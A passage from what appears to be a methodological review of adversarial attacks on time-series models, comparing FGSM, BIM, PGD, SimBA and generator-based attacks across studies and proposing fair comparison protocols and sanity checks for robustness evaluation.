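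| PGD | 27.7% | 7.3% | 20.1% |
| PGD, strongest transfer | 14.9% | 8.0% | 20.7% |
| One perturbation for all series | 29.1% | 6.9% | 10.6% |

In the averages, attack strength increased from FGSM to BIM to PGD only on Series2Vec, although Kroll writes that it did so on all three models. On TS-TCC, BIM was weaker than FGSM, and on TS2Vec the three attacks were equally strong.

To judge whether such gaps are significant, Kroll ranked the attacks on each dataset and averaged the ranks, so that a few datasets with huge drops would not decide the result. Two attacks differ significantly if their average ranks are at least 0.93 apart. On TS-TCC, FGSM and BIM are 0.76 apart, so BIM's poor showing could be due to chance. PGD leads FGSM by 1.31, which is significant.

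The attack in the last row of the table uses an evolutionary search, without gradients, to find a single perturbation that it adds to every series in a dataset. PGD could have used the same perturbation and adapted it to each series, so it should have been much stronger, but on Series2Vec it was slightly weaker. PGD evidently fell short of the worst case, but Kroll doesn't report PGD's step size or number of iterations, so readers can't tell whether those settings were the cause.

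Five very different attacks, including some computed on other models, all reduced TS2Vec's accuracy by about 7% to 8%. This suggests that the white-box attacks got little useful information from its gradients. Kroll attributes the small drops to the way TS2Vec learns patterns at several time scales, which may be right. Testing random noise of the same size would help to interpret the result, because a 7% drop from noise would mean that the gradients had added nothing.

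### Foundation models for forecasting

Zhang and colleagues compared PGD with SimBA, an attack that needs no gradients. SimBA tries one change at a time and keeps it if the loss rises. The table gives the average increase in error over eight datasets, relative to the clean error. The average in the last column uses the stronger of the two attacks on each dataset.

| Model | PGD | SimBA | Stronger of the two |
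|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 3,305% | 224% | 3,305% |
| TimeMoE | 31% | 77% | 77% |
| UniTS | 47% | 7% | 47% |
| Moirai | 92% | 40% | 92% |

TimeMoE looks like the most robust model when tested with PGD alone, but UniTS does when SimBA is added. On weather data, PGD raised TimeMoE's error by only 4%, while SimBA raised it by 41%, so a test with PGD alone would have greatly overstated TimeMoE's robustness.

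Zhang and colleagues multiply ε by the variance of each input to allow for differences in scale. Variance has squared units, so the relative strength of the attack depends on the unit of measurement, which makes comparisons between datasets and models harder. Suppose power readings have a standard deviation of 2 kW. With ε = 0.5, the attack may change each reading by 0.5 × 4 = 2 kW, or one standard deviation. If the same readings are in watts, their variance is 4,000,000, and the attack may change each one by 2,000,000 W, or 1,000 standard deviations. Multiplying ε by the standard deviation instead, or standardising the data first, would avoid this.

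The length of the input also affects how strong an attack appears. When Zhang and colleagues extended the input from 128 to 512 time steps and let PGD change half of them, the error under attack rose more than sevenfold. A comparison of models with different input lengths therefore partly reflects the difference in length.

### Strength against computing time

*GENADA* trains a neural network, the generator, to produce perturbations. Once trained, the generator needs only a forward pass, while the ten-step iterative FGSM needs ten gradient evaluations per series. The iterative attack was stronger in six of the nine combinations of model and dataset, even though the published table favours the generator by giving the best result from several generator designs.

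In the other three combinations, the generator found better perturbations than the iterative attack. The clearest case is the LSTM trained on power-consumption data, the only model on which iterative FGSM had done worse than one-step FGSM. A version of the generator that applies its perturbation in several steps changed 67.4% of this model's predictions, while iterative FGSM changed 11.3%. The LSTM was therefore far from robust, and iterative FGSM had missed many perturbations that would have changed the model's predictions.

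A second experiment supports the same conclusion. *GENADA* also trains generators to copy perturbations from iterative FGSM, and argues that a perfect copy can't be stronger than the original. One generator design was still stronger than iterative FGSM on two models, so its copies must have been imperfect and iterative FGSM must have missed stronger perturbations.

How much time the generator saves depends on the number of series attacked. Each round of its training needs one gradient evaluation of the target model per training series. The power-consumption dataset has 180 training series, so 200 rounds, the maximum used, take 36,000 evaluations. Running ten-step FGSM on the dataset's 180 test series takes 1,800. The generator would therefore save computation only after about 3,600 series. It suits attacks on a continuous stream, but the iterative attack needs less computation for a single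 robustness test.

### A fair comparison

The model, windows, label, loss and each sensor's ε define the problem, so they have to be the same for every attack, as do any rules about overlapping windows or linked sensors. The starting point, step size, number of iterations and number of restarts only define the search, so it is reasonable to tune them separately for each attack. Each attack should get the same number of tuning trials, on windows that the final test doesn't use.

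Zhang and colleagues specify the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge before choosing an attack, following the 2019 guide *On evaluating adversarial robustness* by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues.

Computation needs a common limit too. With 100 gradient evaluations per window, an experimenter could use the settings below.

| Attack | Runs | Iterations per run | Step size | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
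| FGSM | 1 | 1 | ε | 1 |
| BIM | 1 | 100 | 0.04ε | 4 |
| PGD | 1 | 100 | 0.04ε | 4 |
| PGD with restarts | 5 | 20 | 0.2ε | 4 |

Attacks with random starts need a ρ of at least 2, and a value of 4 leaves room for changes of direction. BIM and PGD differ here only in where they start, so any gap between their results comes from PGD's random start. The last two rows show whether five short runs produce a stronger attack than one long run.

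With a limit of 100 gradient evaluations per attack, FGSM uses one and can't use the other 99. It is therefore better to plot the largest error found so far against the number of gradient evaluations, with FGSM as a single point at the left. For regression, an attack that tries both directions gets 50 evaluations for each.

The final result should combine the attacks by keeping the largest error that any of them found for each window and calculating the RMSE from those errors. This estimates the model's worst case better than any single attack does, and it also shows which attacks find errors that the others miss.

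Comparing attacks with similar success rates requires several random seeds. Changing the seed for the starting points shows how much PGD varies from run to run, and retraining the model with a new seed shows whether the result holds for that type of network or only for one trained model. The number of test windows also limits how precisely a success rate can be measured. On the 180 power-consumption test series, a success rate of 67% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. *GENADA* reports 67.4% for the iterative attack and 66.1% for the generator on one transformer, a difference too small to show by itself that the iterative attack is stronger. Since both attacks use the same series, a more sensitive test counts, for each attack, the series on which it alone succeeds.

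Every comparison also needs random noise of the same size as the attack. Telila and colleagues included noise with a variance of 0.1, or a standard deviation of about 0.32, while FGSM changed each reading by 0.5. The noise was therefore a little under two thirds of the size it should have been. This difference can't explain why the noise reduced the pooled-data LSTM's accuracy by less than 2 percentage points when FGSM reduced it by 45.

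### Checks that expose a weak attack

Several relations must hold if the attacks are working properly. They follow from the definition of the ball and can be checked without knowing the true worst case.

| Expected result | Likely fault if it fails |
|---|---|
| No reading changes by more than ε | Missing clipping, or ε in the wrong units |
| Iterative attacks do at least as much damage as FGSM | Smaller ε, too little total movement, or an update that discards earlier steps |
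| More iterations don't weaken an attack | Steps too large, or a program that returns the last window instead of the worst |
| White-box attacks beat transferred and gradient-free ones | Uninformative gradients, or a poor search |
| The error doesn't fall as ε grows | Overshooting |
| The error doesn't stop rising at an arbitrary ε | Step size and iterations that don't grow with ε |
| The attack does more damage than noise of the same size | Wrong loss, wrong sign or a zero gradient |

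Published results fail most of these. The PGD algorithm printed by Telila and colleagues takes ten steps of size ε and never clips, so at ε = 0.5 it could change a reading by up to 5, ten times FGSM's limit. However, they describe the series perturbed by PGD as closer to the originals than those perturbed by FGSM, so their code may have differed from the printed algorithm. They do not report the largest change to any reading, which would show whether PGD exceeded FGSM's limit.

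A check can fail even when the code is correct. On *GENADA*'s power-consumption LSTM and on TimeMoE, the gradients may not lead to the most damaging perturbations. The experimenter should then try other starting points, another loss or an attack without gradients before calling the model robust. Passing every check does not prove robustness either, since all the attacks may have missed the same perturbation.

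Defended models also need to be tested on newly computed perturbations. Galib and Bashyal retrained their networks on attacked data but tested them on the original perturbed windows. The accuracy of their EEG LSTM on the FGSM windows rose from 59% to 81%, almost its clean accuracy of 82%. This was a transfer test, which shows that the retrained LSTM resists perturbations computed for the original one. A new attack on the retrained LSTM could have lowered its accuracy again.
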